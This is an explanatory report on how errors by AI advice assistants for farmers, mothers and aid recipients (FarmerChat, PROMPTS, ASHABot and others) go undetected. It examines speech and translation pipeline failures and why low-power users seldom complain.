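# Overseeing AI assistants whose users have little power to complain

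## Who these assistants serve and who stands between user and model

Since about 2022, aid agencies, charities and governments have begun to offer AI assistants to people who have few other places to ask. These assistants answer questions by text or voice using a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A farmer in Uttar Pradesh might ask how to deal with pests on a lemon crop, a pregnant woman in rural Kenya might ask whether a headache is a danger sign, and a refugee in the United States might ask which documents an office will want to see. The services usually cost users little or nothing, and many users would otherwise wait days or weeks for an adviser or a nurse.

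### The scale of the services

Some of these services have grown very fast. In March 2025 the nonprofit Digital Green was supporting close to 150,000 farmers through its digital services, according to the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*. By June 2026, Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reported more than 1.6 million farmers and 8 million answers, in 16 languages and six countries, for its FarmerChat assistant for small farmers alone. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers run by the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, began with about 100 questions a day. By February 2025 it was receiving about 12,000 a day and had 3 million registered mothers, according to IDRC, a Canadian development research funder. Jacaranda's entry on MIT Solve, a programme that backs social ventures, now lists more than 15,000 questions a day.

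Governments run services of similar size. India's Press Information Bureau reported that Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for farmers who receive a national cash benefit, had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, at over 8,000 a day in 11 languages. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that farmers and frontline staff in Maharashtra downloaded the state's chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, more than 3 million times within a few months.

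Humanitarian agencies are further behind. The International Rescue Committee has reached more than 20 million people since 2015 through Signpost, its information service for people in crises, but mostly through websites and social media, with human staff replying. Its AI agents have so far run as pilots in eight countries.

Nearly all these numbers come from the organisations themselves or their funders, and they count different things. Download counts, for example, may include people who never open the app. Counts can differ even for a single service, as they do for FarmerChat. *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*, Sharma's article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which supports FarmerChat, reports more than 10 million queries, while Digital Green reports 8 million answers. Neither explains the difference.

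### The chain of parties

Several parties stand between the user and the model. The model developer trains the model. A technical platform, which may be a firm or software, connects it to WhatsApp, SMS, the telephone or an app. The deploying organisation is the charity, aid agency or government body that offers the assistant to the public. Frontline workers (health workers, farm advisers, aid workers) deal with people face to face or use the assistant on their behalf. The end user is whoever asks the question, and the affected person is whoever is affected by the answer. They are often the same person, but when a community health worker asks about a patient's dose, the worker is the end user and the patient is the affected person.

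| Party | What it usually sees | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that reaches its servers, if it hosts the model; nothing, if the deploying organisation runs its own copy | Investors, paying customers, regulators |
| Technical platform | Phone numbers, times and traffic; sometimes the messages too | The organisations that pay for it, regulators |
| Deploying organisation | The record of questions and replies | Funders and a board, or ministers |
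| Frontline worker | The person, the field or the clinic; the reply only if someone shows it or the worker asked for it | An employer |
| End user | The question, the reply and often what happened next | Nobody in the chain, unless the user is a worker |
| Affected person | Sometimes only what happened next | Nobody in the chain |

The deploying organisation holds the fullest written record and uses it. Jacaranda's director of technology told Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* that the organisation trains its model on mothers' questions to get the tone and even the greetings right. Sharma quotes a Rockefeller Foundation vice president who calls FarmerChat's store of questions one of the largest datasets in the world on the concerns of small farmers. But the record normally ends with the reply, so the organisation mostly does not know, as the farmer does, whether the crop was sprayed and whether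 it lived.

Real chains are more complicated than the table shows. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes how OpenAI supplies models for FarmerChat, Digital Green fine-tunes them (trains them further on its own material), and public farm advisers and telecom networks help carry the service to farmers. PROMPTS runs on an adapted version of Gemma, a model that Google lets others download. Kisan e-Mitra has an extra link. Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* describes a nonprofit's chatbot that farmers reach through a government portal and that depends on a separate system, Bhashini, for its languages. A farmer who gets a bad answer there cannot tell whether the chatbot, the portal or Bhashini caused it.

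The International Rescue Committee asks who is responsible when an aid agency uses another company's technology and the output is wrong. It has responded by designing its own AI agents, each with a defined role and limits on what it may handle. Companies such as Google, Cisco and Anthropic, or their charitable arms, still provide money, tools or computing power.

Users seldom fund these assistants themselves. PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother, and Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* reports that Kenyan counties cover a tenth of that and philanthropy covers the rest. Organisations funded this way owe their donors formal reports, but any obligations they have to mothers are much harder to enforce.

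### Three forms of deployment

In the direct form, nobody stands between the end user and the assistant while they exchange messages. In MahaVISTAAR, for example, a farmer asks a question by voice or text. The software translates it if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the Department of Agriculture, and returns a short answer for the farmer's village or district with a note of its sources. Transcription and translation can add errors before the search starts. The source note helps a farmer who can read it and knows the institute. Other farmers may be unable to spot a mistake, since they asked because they did not know the answer, and nobody else sees the reply as it arrives.

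Other services reach people through a frontline worker. FarmerChat began with more than 5,000 government extension agents, who visit villages to advise farmers on crops and pests. Many agents come from the same communities as the farmers, so they have some chance of spotting advice that makes no sense locally. In early pilots at the International Rescue Committee, staff reviewed the AI system's responses before sharing them, and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. The systems met the agency's quality standards roughly 75% of the time, and staff had a chance to stop the responses that fell short.

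A helpdesk divides messages between software and staff, and PROMPTS is the clearest case. According to somewhat older figures from the Rockefeller Foundation, its AI system answered about 70% of 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions and passed the urgent or complicated 30% to about a dozen trained nurses. If all twelve worked every day, each would receive 250 to 300 questions a day. Nurses handle the questions that seem most dangerous, but the software has to identify them, and a nurse may never see a message that it wrongly sorts as routine.

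Over time, services generally put fewer people between the user and the model. FarmerChat now reaches farmers directly on their phones, and some of the International Rescue Committee's agents reply directly to users. This shift is understandable, since Sharma reports that a single extension worker in many parts of India may serve more than 5,000 farmers. The next step is for assistants to carry out tasks as well as give advice. Maharashtra wants MahaVISTAAR to help farmers fill in benefit forms, and Digital Green plans for FarmerChat to compare fertiliser prices and arrange the purchase. An error could then cost a farmer money before anyone has had time to question the advice.

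### Oversight as detection plus correction

Telling a farmer to "apply fertiliser" is close to useless, so Digital Green has worked towards more exact answers. Sharma gives the example of 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses. But when advice is this exact, a farmer who follows a wrong rate can burn the crop.

Oversight of such a service consists of detection and correction. Detection happens when someone able to act learns that an answer was wrong or harmful. Correction is a change that stops the assistant from repeating the error, such as an edit to the knowledge base (the approved documents the assistant searches before it answers). If a farmer sees scorched leaves and suspects the advice, detection has not yet happened, because the farmer cannot change the assistant and nobody who can has heard about the problem. An agronomist who sees the bad application rate in a log is one step further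 along, but cannot correct the error without authority over the knowledge base.

Remedy is a separate matter and covers what a harmed person receives, such as a corrected answer, a reversed decision or compensation. Fixing the rate protects later farmers but doesn't help one who has already lost the crop.

### Exit and voice

Companies fix many problems in ordinary consumer products because customers force them to. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers do this, exit and voice. Customers exit when they stop buying or switch to a rival, and managers see from the falling sales that something is wrong. Customers use voice when they complain to the firm or to anyone with influence over it. If a banking app shows wrong balances, some customers close their accounts, while others ring the helpline, post angry reviews or call a journalist. The bank loses money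 from the closed accounts and learns the reason from the complaints.

Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up paper first published in 1974, noted that voice (complaining) takes time, effort and sometimes money, while exit (leaving) usually takes little of any of them. But voice gives the provider detailed information, and silent exit gives almost none. Silence is also easy to misread. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later return to these ideas, recalls Hirschman's point that political scientists had seen only acquiescence or indifference as the alternative to voice, when discontented people could also leave.

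In the follow-up paper, Hirschman also considers services whose quality buyers cannot judge, such as medical care. Neither exit nor voice is likely to protect these buyers well, so the usual remedy is public intervention or self-policing by the sellers. But in some new services, he adds, demand has grown faster than knowledge, and the providers do not yet know how to do the job either. Voice matters a great deal in such cases because the providers need educating. Farm and health assistants seem to fit both descriptions. Their users often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and their makers are still learning what a good answer looks like in Swahili or for a guava orchard. Complaints about these assistants would be unusually valuable but are also unusually hard to make.

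### Why both work poorly here

Being able to leave an assistant protects users only if they have an alternative. A 2025 study by 60 Decibels, cited by Digital Green, found that 73% of FarmerChat users were getting digital farm advice for the first time. For many of them, leaving means waiting for the extension worker again. This is starting to change in India. The national government launched Bharat-VISTAAR in February 2026, initially in Hindi and English, and NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* notes that people without smartphones can use it by voice. A farmer in Maharashtra may therefore now have two government assistants to choose from. But a second assistant helps only farmers who can tell which of two confident answers is right, and a free service loses no sales when users give up on it. Fast growth can also hide how many people leave,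 because new users keep the total rising.

Users who depend on a provider may hesitate to complain about its service. Public health facilities enrol mothers in PROMPTS, and a woman may not want to criticise a service that she associates with the clinic where she expects to give birth. Kerala's state government is building a farm platform, KATHIR, that offers advice to farmers and also holds data on more than 3 million of them. Officials use this data to direct subsidies and disaster aid, so farmers may hesitate to complain even if nobody threatens them. The Kisan e-Mitra chatbot is itself a complaints channel. Wadhwani AI credits it with resolving over 3 million grievances for more than 290,000 farmers, or about ten each, which suggests that many of the grievances were ordinary questions and that a reply counted as a resolution.

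Low literacy, poor eyesight and the cost of data can also make it hard for users to complain. Devex's *AI for agriculture* describes FarmerChat as a tool for people with low literacy, who can ask questions by voice or photograph, but being able to ask aloud doesn't help them complain if the complaint form is in writing. PROMPTS began with text messages, and Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health* says that Jacaranda is now working on voice for mothers who read little or cannot see well. When the Kenyan operator Safaricom let farmers use FarmerChat without paying for data, they sent nearly 1.2 times as many messages as other users, according to CGAP's *Beyond Chat*, so price probably keeps some messages from being sent.

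People also need some idea of what they are using, because they have little reason to report a mistake if they are unsure whether anyone is at the other end. One mother told IDRC that she only understood PROMPTS was "real" when someone from the service phoned her.

Consumers elsewhere can turn to a newspaper, a regulator or a lawyer for help. Losing half a hectare of wheat is a disaster for the household that planted it, but the claim is too small for most lawyers to take and the story too ordinary for most reporters to cover.

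None of this proves that the assistants do more harm than the services they supplement. The Center for Global Development argues that policymakers may find a known error rate acceptable, especially where the human service was already limited. It suggests that funders could require suppliers to report how often their systems depart from intended behaviour. That seems sensible, but it would give leverage to the funders, who never receive the advice.

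Users also differ a great deal. About 4,700 teachers in north-east Nigeria use aprendIA, a classroom assistant from the International Rescue Committee. They are educated and judge lessons for a living, and the agency runs the service with their state education ministries, so a teacher at least knows of an office to complain to. The extension agents who first used FarmerChat had employers and colleagues to tell. "Low power" describes a user's position, not their ability. A farmer may know a particular field better than any agronomist and speak up at every village meeting, yet have no way to reach the person who can change the fertiliser rate.

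## How an answer goes wrong between the question and the reply

A farmer who phones an advice line hears a single voice, but several pieces of software have worked on the answer in turn, and any of them can introduce an error. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) draws on AIEP, a Gates Foundation initiative in which five teams, including FarmerChat's, built prototype assistants for farmers in Kenya and Bihar, India. The prototypes differed in detail but shared a basic design, which the paper explains through an imagined call from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya.

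### A question from Embu County

The rains are late, so the farmer calls the service and asks in Swahili when to plant. A speech recognition model turns the recording into text, and a translation model turns the text into English, because most of the prototypes searched and answered in English. The system then identifies the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and fetches a forecast. A language model finds planting advice in the knowledge base and writes an answer that fits the forecast. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, a speech synthesis model reads it aloud, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

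Errors can start with the recording. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied FarmerChat questions in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, recorded on cheap phones with pumps, tractors and televisions in the background. About one recording in five has more than one speaker, often because a relative or an extension worker is helping with the app. In the Hindi recordings, speech recognition turned the word for medicine or pesticide into "claim" 335 times, fertiliser into "food" 194 times and seed into "in between" 153 times. With one commercial speech system, the transcript lost the point of the question in 6% of the quietest clips and 10% of the noisiest, as judged by a language model. Field teams in Africa and India had already found that speech systems failed to recognise some languages and misread some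 accents, according to Microsoft Research's *Paza*.

Very few people could spot such a transcription mistake. FarmerChat's live system treated each transcript as if the farmer had typed it, without checking whether it made sense. A question about food looks normal in a log, so staff would have to play the recording and know the language to find out that the farmer had asked about fertiliser.

Translation adds its own errors. When one Hindi speaker said "mushroom", the speech recogniser transcribed a similar-sounding word, which the translation model correctly translated as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. Two of the best translation systems also translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money". For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, Digital Green and its partners gathered 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained the best recogniser then available.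 It did much worse once they joined it to a translation model, possibly because the two handled Gikuyu's accent marks differently. Testing the recogniser alone would have missed this. Bilingual staff can catch a translation error by comparing the two texts, but farmers can't, because they never see the English.

The search can then fetch a planting calendar for the wrong region, or find nothing because nobody has added one. If the transcript had garbled "Embu", the forecast might be for another county. Even when the search finds the right page, the language model can misread it or add a detail that it does not contain. Collis and colleagues warn that searching approved documents is not a full safety mechanism. Searching and writing the answer are the easiest steps to inspect, because the system can record which passages it used. An agronomist can compare the answer with those passages.

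On the way back to the farmer, a translation could drop a "not" or change a unit, and an agronomist who had approved the English answer would not know. The synthetic voice could then garble a product name. Only the farmer would hear the mistake, and on a telephone line she might hear it just once. In a survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP assistants, a third said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so.

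### How small errors add up

Suppose that five of these steps (speech recognition, translation into English, search, answer, translation back) each work 95% of the time, and that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The chance that all five work is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one question in four goes wrong somewhere, even though each supplier can truthfully advertise 95%. Adding speech synthesis as a sixth step lowers the chance that every step works to 74%. For all five steps to work 95% of the time, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

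The 95% is an illustration, but a plausible one. FarmerChat's speech recognition lost the meaning of 6% to 10% of questions and captured another 11% or 12% only in part. Translation quality depends heavily on the tool. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), linguists checked machine translations of Rwandan health workers' questions from Kinyarwanda into English. They left unchanged 21% of an older tool's translations and 96% of those from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Some of their edits were probably minor, so the share of translations they edited is not quite an error rate.

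Real failures, however, are not independent. Noise from a tractor can spoil the transcript, which leaves the translation model with nonsense to translate and sends the search to the wrong page. When failures bunch together, fewer questions go wrong. If each of the five steps failed on 5% of questions, 95% of answers would still be sound if the steps all failed on the same questions, but only 75% would be if no two steps ever failed on the same one. The 77% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, and a real system whose steps each work 95% of the time would probably do better. But bunching also means that the same people get the bad answers. A farmer with an old phone and an unusual dialect may get one useless reply after another from a service whose average accuracy is high.

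Steps also differ in how much they lower the quality of the answer. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,001 quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, and graded its answers from 1 to 5. The model scored 3.63 with a perfect Telugu transcript and 3.52 with a human translation into English. Machine translation of the same perfect transcript lowered the score to 2.74, whereas speech recognition without translation lowered it to 3.40 or 3.09, depending on the speech system. When both speech recognition and machine translation were used, the model scored between 2.44 and 2.80.

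In one case, speech recognition turned "What causes ringworm?" into a question about whether hunting causes something called Samar, and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Even a good translation can lose context. Asked in Telugu about "our country's" first satellite, the model correctly named India's Aryabhata, but it answered Sputnik when asked the same question in English.

### Models that work directly from sound

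Newer models can merge several of these steps. Some translate and answer in one step, which Collis and colleagues found workable for Swahili and Hindi. Others answer directly from the recording, without a separate transcript. Merging steps ought to help. *DASHA* (2026), a study of doctors' conversations in mixed Hindi and English, points out that a later step cannot recover what an earlier one lost.

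The evidence so far is mixed on whether models that work directly from audio do better than chains that transcribe the speech first. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that a direct-audio model beat a comparable chain on noisy Korean questions. *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) reports that, on African-accented speech, chains were better at judging whether a statement followed from a recording. In Akkiraju and colleagues' Telugu test, Gemini scored 3.28 when it worked directly from the audio, between its scores with the two machine transcripts. It also confused the words for "fruit" and "festival", and named a festival when asked for the state fruit of Telangana.

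Merging the steps may change less than it seems to. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared direct-audio models with chains built on the same language models, using English speech. One of the direct models formed something close to a transcript internally, and when it and its matching chain both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Background chatter hurt the direct models more than the chains. On one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a chain by 2 percentage points in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 when the chatter was as loud as the speaker.

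For oversight, the main drawback of merging is the loss of the transcript. Digital Green's engineers kept a written transcript in their design partly because without one they could judge only the final answer. Staff looking into a complaint would have only the recording and the reply, with no intermediate record to show where the answer went wrong.

### ASHABot's pilot test

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) gives a rare count of how often a working assistant fails between the question and the reply. It describes a WhatsApp assistant that Microsoft Research built with Khushi Baby, an Indian nonprofit, for the community health workers known as ASHAs. The assistant takes text or voice questions in Hindi, searches a knowledge base of government guidelines and training handbooks, and uses GPT-4 to write the answer. If it finds no answer in the knowledge base, it replies "I don't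 know".

Between March and May 2024, Khushi Baby's field workers asked ASHABot 374 questions and judged the replies. They marked 273 as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as inaccurate. The other 75 were "I don't know". So 73% of the questions got a full and correct answer, which happens to be close to the 77% calculated above. But most of the failures were fairly safe, because a health worker who reads "I don't know" can ask someone else. Of the 299 questions ASHABot did answer, it got 3% wrong.

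That 3% may be too low, because the judges were field workers, not clinicians. Two doctors also reviewed ASHABot's replies. One read 63 and gave them an average accuracy score of 94%, and the other read 100 and gave them an average of 85%.

Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. Better speech recognition or a better model would not have prevented these errors, and a nurse who looked up the dose in the same handbook could have made the same mistake. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the assistant to prefer recent updates, which somebody then has to keep current.

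Most of the "I don't know" replies came from transcription and translation errors. The translation software translated "ASHA", the health workers' title, as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. Speech recognition turned Antara, an injectable contraceptive, into "Anna". The team made a small dictionary of such words and began giving GPT-4 the Hindi question alongside the English one. Adding the Hindi question made little difference, with 32 "I don't know" replies against 35 for English alone.

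The team also began to show users the transcript of their voice message whenever the reply was "I don't know", so that they could see what had gone wrong and rephrase. This is a simple and sensible change, but users need the transcript more when a misheard question gets a confident answer, and in that case they don't see it.

A later step can sometimes repair an earlier one. In the field deployment that followed, a health worker asked about a newborn's slow breathing, but the transcript read "slow mother-in-law" (the Hindi words are *saans* and *saas*). ASHABot first pointed out a likely translation error, then discussed slow breathing. This worked because the transcript was absurd. "Which food should I use on my wheat?" is odd but answerable, so a model may answer it without correcting the error.

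### Four kinds of error

It helps to separate four kinds of error, because different people are able to catch them.

If the system mishears a question, its answer may be correct for a different question. A reviewer who compares the reply with the mistaken transcript will pass it. The farmer has the best chance of noticing the error, if the reply is plainly off the subject. Software can't safely correct every misheard word. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues sorted almost 14,000 pairs of sound-alike farming words and found that 74% had different meanings, so their correction software leaves those pairs alone to avoid replacing a right word with a wrong one. They have also built a stage that flags a doubtful crop, chemical or dose so that the answering model can hedge or ask for the missing detail, but they have not yet measured how well it works.

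The familiar error is a wrong fact, such as a mistaken dose. Farmers and patients can seldom recognise one, but any competent agronomist or nurse who reads the log can. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 200 pesticide questions with experts' advice. Standard models contradicted the experts about six times, and the paper's own models, trained on expert-checked facts, did so about three times. The numbers are too small to prove that the training helped, but even three contradictions in 200 would matter at FarmerChat's scale.

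Other advice is right in general but unsafe or impossible to follow where the user lives. Experts recommend different treatments for rice pests in Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and the pesticide rules differ. An agronomist from another region could approve a product that is banned locally. The right answer can also depend on what grew in the field last year, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and what the farmer can afford, and the question may not mention any of these. Half of the surveyed AIEP users who had not acted on the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Users quickly find out when advice is impossible to follow, but they may never learn that it was unsafe.

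A missing warning is the hardest of the four to catch, because every sentence in the reply can be true. To notice it, a reader has to know what the answer should have contained. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues broke experts' answers to farmers' questions into single facts, about nine per answer, and counted how many appeared in the models' replies. Without extra training, GPT-4o included 28.5% of them, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, included 42%. Extra training raised GPT-4o's share to between 51% and 59%. These are old models, and many of the missing facts were not warnings. Still, the team considers leaving out a dose or a precaution more dangerous than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. Checking only for false statements would miss these omissions.

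Raters can also disagree about how to count a missing warning. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) had two fluent Hausa speakers grade models' answers to health questions, including emergencies such as a child with malaria who cannot drink. The raters disagreed on whether 22 of 128 answers were harmful, nearly always over garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater judged what the reply contained, while the other considered what would happen to a patient who wasn't told to seek urgent care. The researchers decided that failing to pass on urgent advice in an emergency counts as harm. That seems right, but it means published harm rates depend on a definition that readers may not notice.

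### The same question in two languages

Researchers have compared answers across languages, for example to refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, and to health workers' questions in Kinyarwanda. The results depend heavily on the model.

The Rwandan results are encouraging, but they test only the answer step. Rutunda and colleagues collected questions from 101 community health workers and had senior doctors rate answers from five models and from local general practitioners and nurses. In English, the best models averaged more than 4.5 out of 5. In Kinyarwanda, four of the models lost only 0.15 points on average and still beat the clinicians, whose shorter answers lost marks for leaving out important information. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The health workers had recorded their questions in quiet places and linguists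 had corrected every transcript, so the errors of the earlier steps had already been removed.

Small models that run on an organisation's own computers do far worse than leading models in Hausa. Gabriel and colleagues asked matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease, scoring a correct answer 2 and a harmful one −1. Five small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading Gemini model scored 2.00 and 1.75. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it gave them no advantage in Hausa. One of the general models sometimes replied in Swahili. The study is small, with 12 questions in each language, but the gap between the two kinds of model is too wide to be due to chance. The finding matters for charities with tight budgets, poor connections or private data, which have good reasons to prefer small models.

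*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study in this group and the most dated. Health experts labelled replies to about 14,000 questions, mostly in Nepali, from more than 9,000 people. They judged 62.1% of the replies accurate, but only 35.1% "proper", meaning accurate, complete, in the right language and free of other faults. They found 74% inadequate because something necessary was missing. About one question in ten was asked in Nepali but answered in English. Fewer than 1% of replies were unsafe by the experts' definition, which covered the mishandling of violence, abuse and mental health crises.

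These figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The researchers gathered the questions in 2023 and early 2024 and used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. They also capped the length of its replies, which cut off 65% of them mid-sentence and must account for much of the missing information. When they put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, accuracy rose from 26% to 50%.

Most users typed their Nepali in Roman letters, as people often do on phones, instead of the Devanagari script. In that rerun, GPT-4 gave 21 inaccurate answers, and 17 of them were Roman-letter replies to such questions. It did better when it replied to these questions in Devanagari. A test that used only Nepali written in Devanagari would have missed most of those errors.

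## What has to happen before a user complains

Researchers found the errors described so far by asking experts or fieldworkers to look for them. In daily use, a service also depends on users to report problems. CHS Alliance's *Managing complaints best practice guide* (2023), written for aid organisations, describes a complaint as a criticism from someone who expects a reply and wants something to change. By that definition, a farmer who grumbles to a neighbour or taps a thumbs-down when the app asks for a rating hasn't complained.

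Before an unprompted complaint can do any good, the user has to notice that the answer was wrong and blame the assistant rather than the phone or the weather. The user then has to know of a complaint channel, be able to use and afford it, and dare to complain. Finally, somebody has to record the complaint and pass it on.

### From errors to complaints

The number of complaints that arrive can be written as a product:

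complaints received = harmful answers × P(notice) × P(blame) × P(know) × P(use) × P(record)

Each probability applies only to users who completed the previous step. P(use) is the probability that a user both can use a channel and dares to. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Left from 1,000 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the error | 0.3 | 300 |
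| The user blames the assistant | 0.5 | 150 |
| The user knows a channel | 0.4 | 60 |
| The user can use it and dares to | 0.3 | 18 |
| Someone records the complaint and passes it on | 0.5 | 9 |

None of these probabilities is implausibly low, yet the organisation hears about fewer than 1% of the harmful answers. Unless it knows the probabilities, it can't estimate the number of harmful answers from the nine complaints it receives. If one harmful answer in ten led to a recorded complaint, nine complaints would suggest about 90 harmful answers, not 1,000.

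Improving complaint channels has limited benefit because it mostly affects the last three steps. Even with a perfect channel, the organisation in this example would hear about only 150 harmful answers. The other 850 users would never look for a channel, because they either saw nothing wrong or blamed something else.

### Noticing the error and blaming the assistant

In 2020, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues showed 21 Indian health workers a video of an imaginary app that diagnosed pneumonia in a child (*Community Health Worker Perceptions of AI-Enabled mHealth Applications*, 2021). The video mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes, but 17 of the women said they would trust it. Fifteen expected to recognize its mistakes because of their own training, and only one thought she might miss an error. Yet six said they would believe the app over their own diagnosis if the two disagreed. The researchers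 suspect that in practice many health workers would not challenge it.

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave 35 health workers a mock app that graded jaundice in newborns, with dolls as the patients. Many treated its output like a thermometer reading, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the app's explanation clashed with their intuition, they began to doubt what they knew about jaundice.

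Both studies used mock-ups of diagnostic apps, and a health worker may find a written answer easier to check against a handbook than an app's diagnosis. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) warns that health workers increasingly have to use AI tools whose failures they are not equipped to identify, but it relies largely on the same line of research.

Users who do notice an error may work around it without telling anyone. Twelve of the 21 women in the first study said they would run the app again if it seemed wrong, in some cases until it agreed with them. That might protect the patient, but the developer would not learn about the error. Three said they would hide the app's mistakes from patients to keep their trust, which would make it hard for those patients to complain. One planned to say that she felt ill and would come back later.

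Users may also blame the wrong thing. A farmer whose crop fails after bad advice may suspect the seed, the rain or her own measuring, and some of these may have contributed. People make similar mistakes with software. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and 14 ran into at least one operational error. One agent, Operator, generally froze without explanation, and many users blamed the website, their security settings or their own mistakes. The participants were probably more used to computers than most people who ask FarmerChat about pests.

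Health workers might also mistake a failure of the AI for a failure of the network. Vota (2025), in *How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?*, points out that a poor connection, a faulty phone and a model error can look identical to the user but need different responses. This is plausible, since 16 of the 21 women interviewed in 2020 raised problems such as slow data, lack of airtime or a flat battery. But Vota poses it as an open question, and the interviews did not test whether the women could tell the two apart. Confusion seems most likely when the assistant returns nothing or an answer that is plainly off the subject, and less likely when it gives the wrong dose in a fluent reply, which doesn't look like a problem at all.

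### Knowing where to complain

Aid agencies have run complaint channels for years, and their records give the best available evidence on the remaining steps. Many agencies have signed up to the Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of nine commitments to people in crisis. CHS Alliance's *Comparison table CHS 2014 2024* (2024) shows how the fifth commitment, which covers complaints, changed when the standard was revised. Under the 2014 text, agencies promised people access to safe and responsive mechanisms for handling complaints. Under the current text, people "can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed". An agency could claim to meet the old wording by opening a hotline, but the new wording also requires that the complaints be addressed.

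Agencies have found this commitment hard to keep. CHS Alliance (2019) reported that it scored lowest of all in the network's verification data.

Many aid recipients do not know that a complaint channel exists. In a survey in the Central African Republic by Ground Truth Solutions (2021), a nonprofit that asks aid recipients what they think of aid, only 26% said they knew how to give feedback or complain. After an earthquake in Haiti, Ground Truth Solutions (2022) asked respondents about their community instead, and 23% thought it knew how. In Somalia, the *Affected People & Field Staff Survey* (2017) found that half of respondents did not know how to file a complaint.

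These figures are old, and awareness is not low everywhere. REACH's *Advancing accountability to frontline communities* (2025) found that most residents interviewed near the front line in Ukraine in 2025 knew at least one channel, and that hotlines were the best known. The interviews probably overstate awareness, because local authorities often help find participants and tend to invite people who already know how aid works. Trumanitarian's podcast *Less of the same*, with Ground Truth Solutions' head of policy, describes Chad as another exception, where communities feel able to give feedback.

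None of these surveys asked about AI assistants. A farmer might know about an agency's hotline but not think to use it to report a bad answer from an assistant on their phone. This step should be the easiest to improve, since the assistant can explain how to complain in the same conversation as the advice, while a poster at a distribution point reaches only the people who walk past it.

### Getting through

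Knowing a hotline number is little use if nobody answers. Residents of Chernihiv region told REACH researchers that they had to call a hotline for two or three hours to get through, and one said people don't have that much time. For someone who pays for calls or borrows a phone, getting through may be more trouble than a correct answer is worth.

REACH also analysed 31,785 contacts that one large aid organisation in Ukraine received between January 2024 and April 2025. Just 1% of them, roughly 320, were complaints. Another 9% were thank-you messages, and nearly all the rest were requests for information. Women made 79% of the contacts, people over 60 made 45%, and 92% came by phone. Only 14% came from people the organisation was helping.

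That 1% could also mean that most callers had little to complain about, since 84% of Ukrainians who received aid said in a separate national survey that they were generally satisfied with it. But staff on such a line have to spend time on about 90 questions for every complaint, and some people probably hang up before anyone answers.

Others cannot take part because they cannot read or do not understand the language used. In Somalia, callers to a radio project said that written drought warnings had limited reach because many people cannot read, and several asked for voice messages. *Somalia & Somaliland Q1 Deep Dive Report January to March 2026* (2026), from the independent feedback service Talk to Loop, describes a speaker of Kizigua, a minority language, who could not follow the dialect doctors used.

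For AI assistants, this barrier affects the people who are likely to get the worst answers. If the model handles a user's language poorly, the hotline staff may not speak that language either. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers go to speakers of the main language, and one in 25 leads to a recorded complaint. The other 800 go to speakers of a minority language, and only one in 800 leads to a complaint. The organisation again receives nine complaints, but eight come from speakers of the main language, who received only a fifth of the harmful answers. Managers who set priorities by counting complaints would fix the main language first.

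### Fear of losing aid

Some people know of a complaint channel and could use it but are afraid to. The clearest evidence concerns sexual exploitation, where the perpetrator may control what the victim's family eats. The UK government's *Sexual exploitation abuse and harassment in the aid sector*, a listening exercise with victims and survivors, found that people commonly feared a backlash from perpetrators who could deny them vital aid. Ground Truth Solutions' *Listening is not enough* (2022), which covers ten crises, describes as commonplace reports of people being sexually exploited to get on distribution lists. A woman in the Central African Republic said that girls were added to a list only after the people responsible had slept with them.

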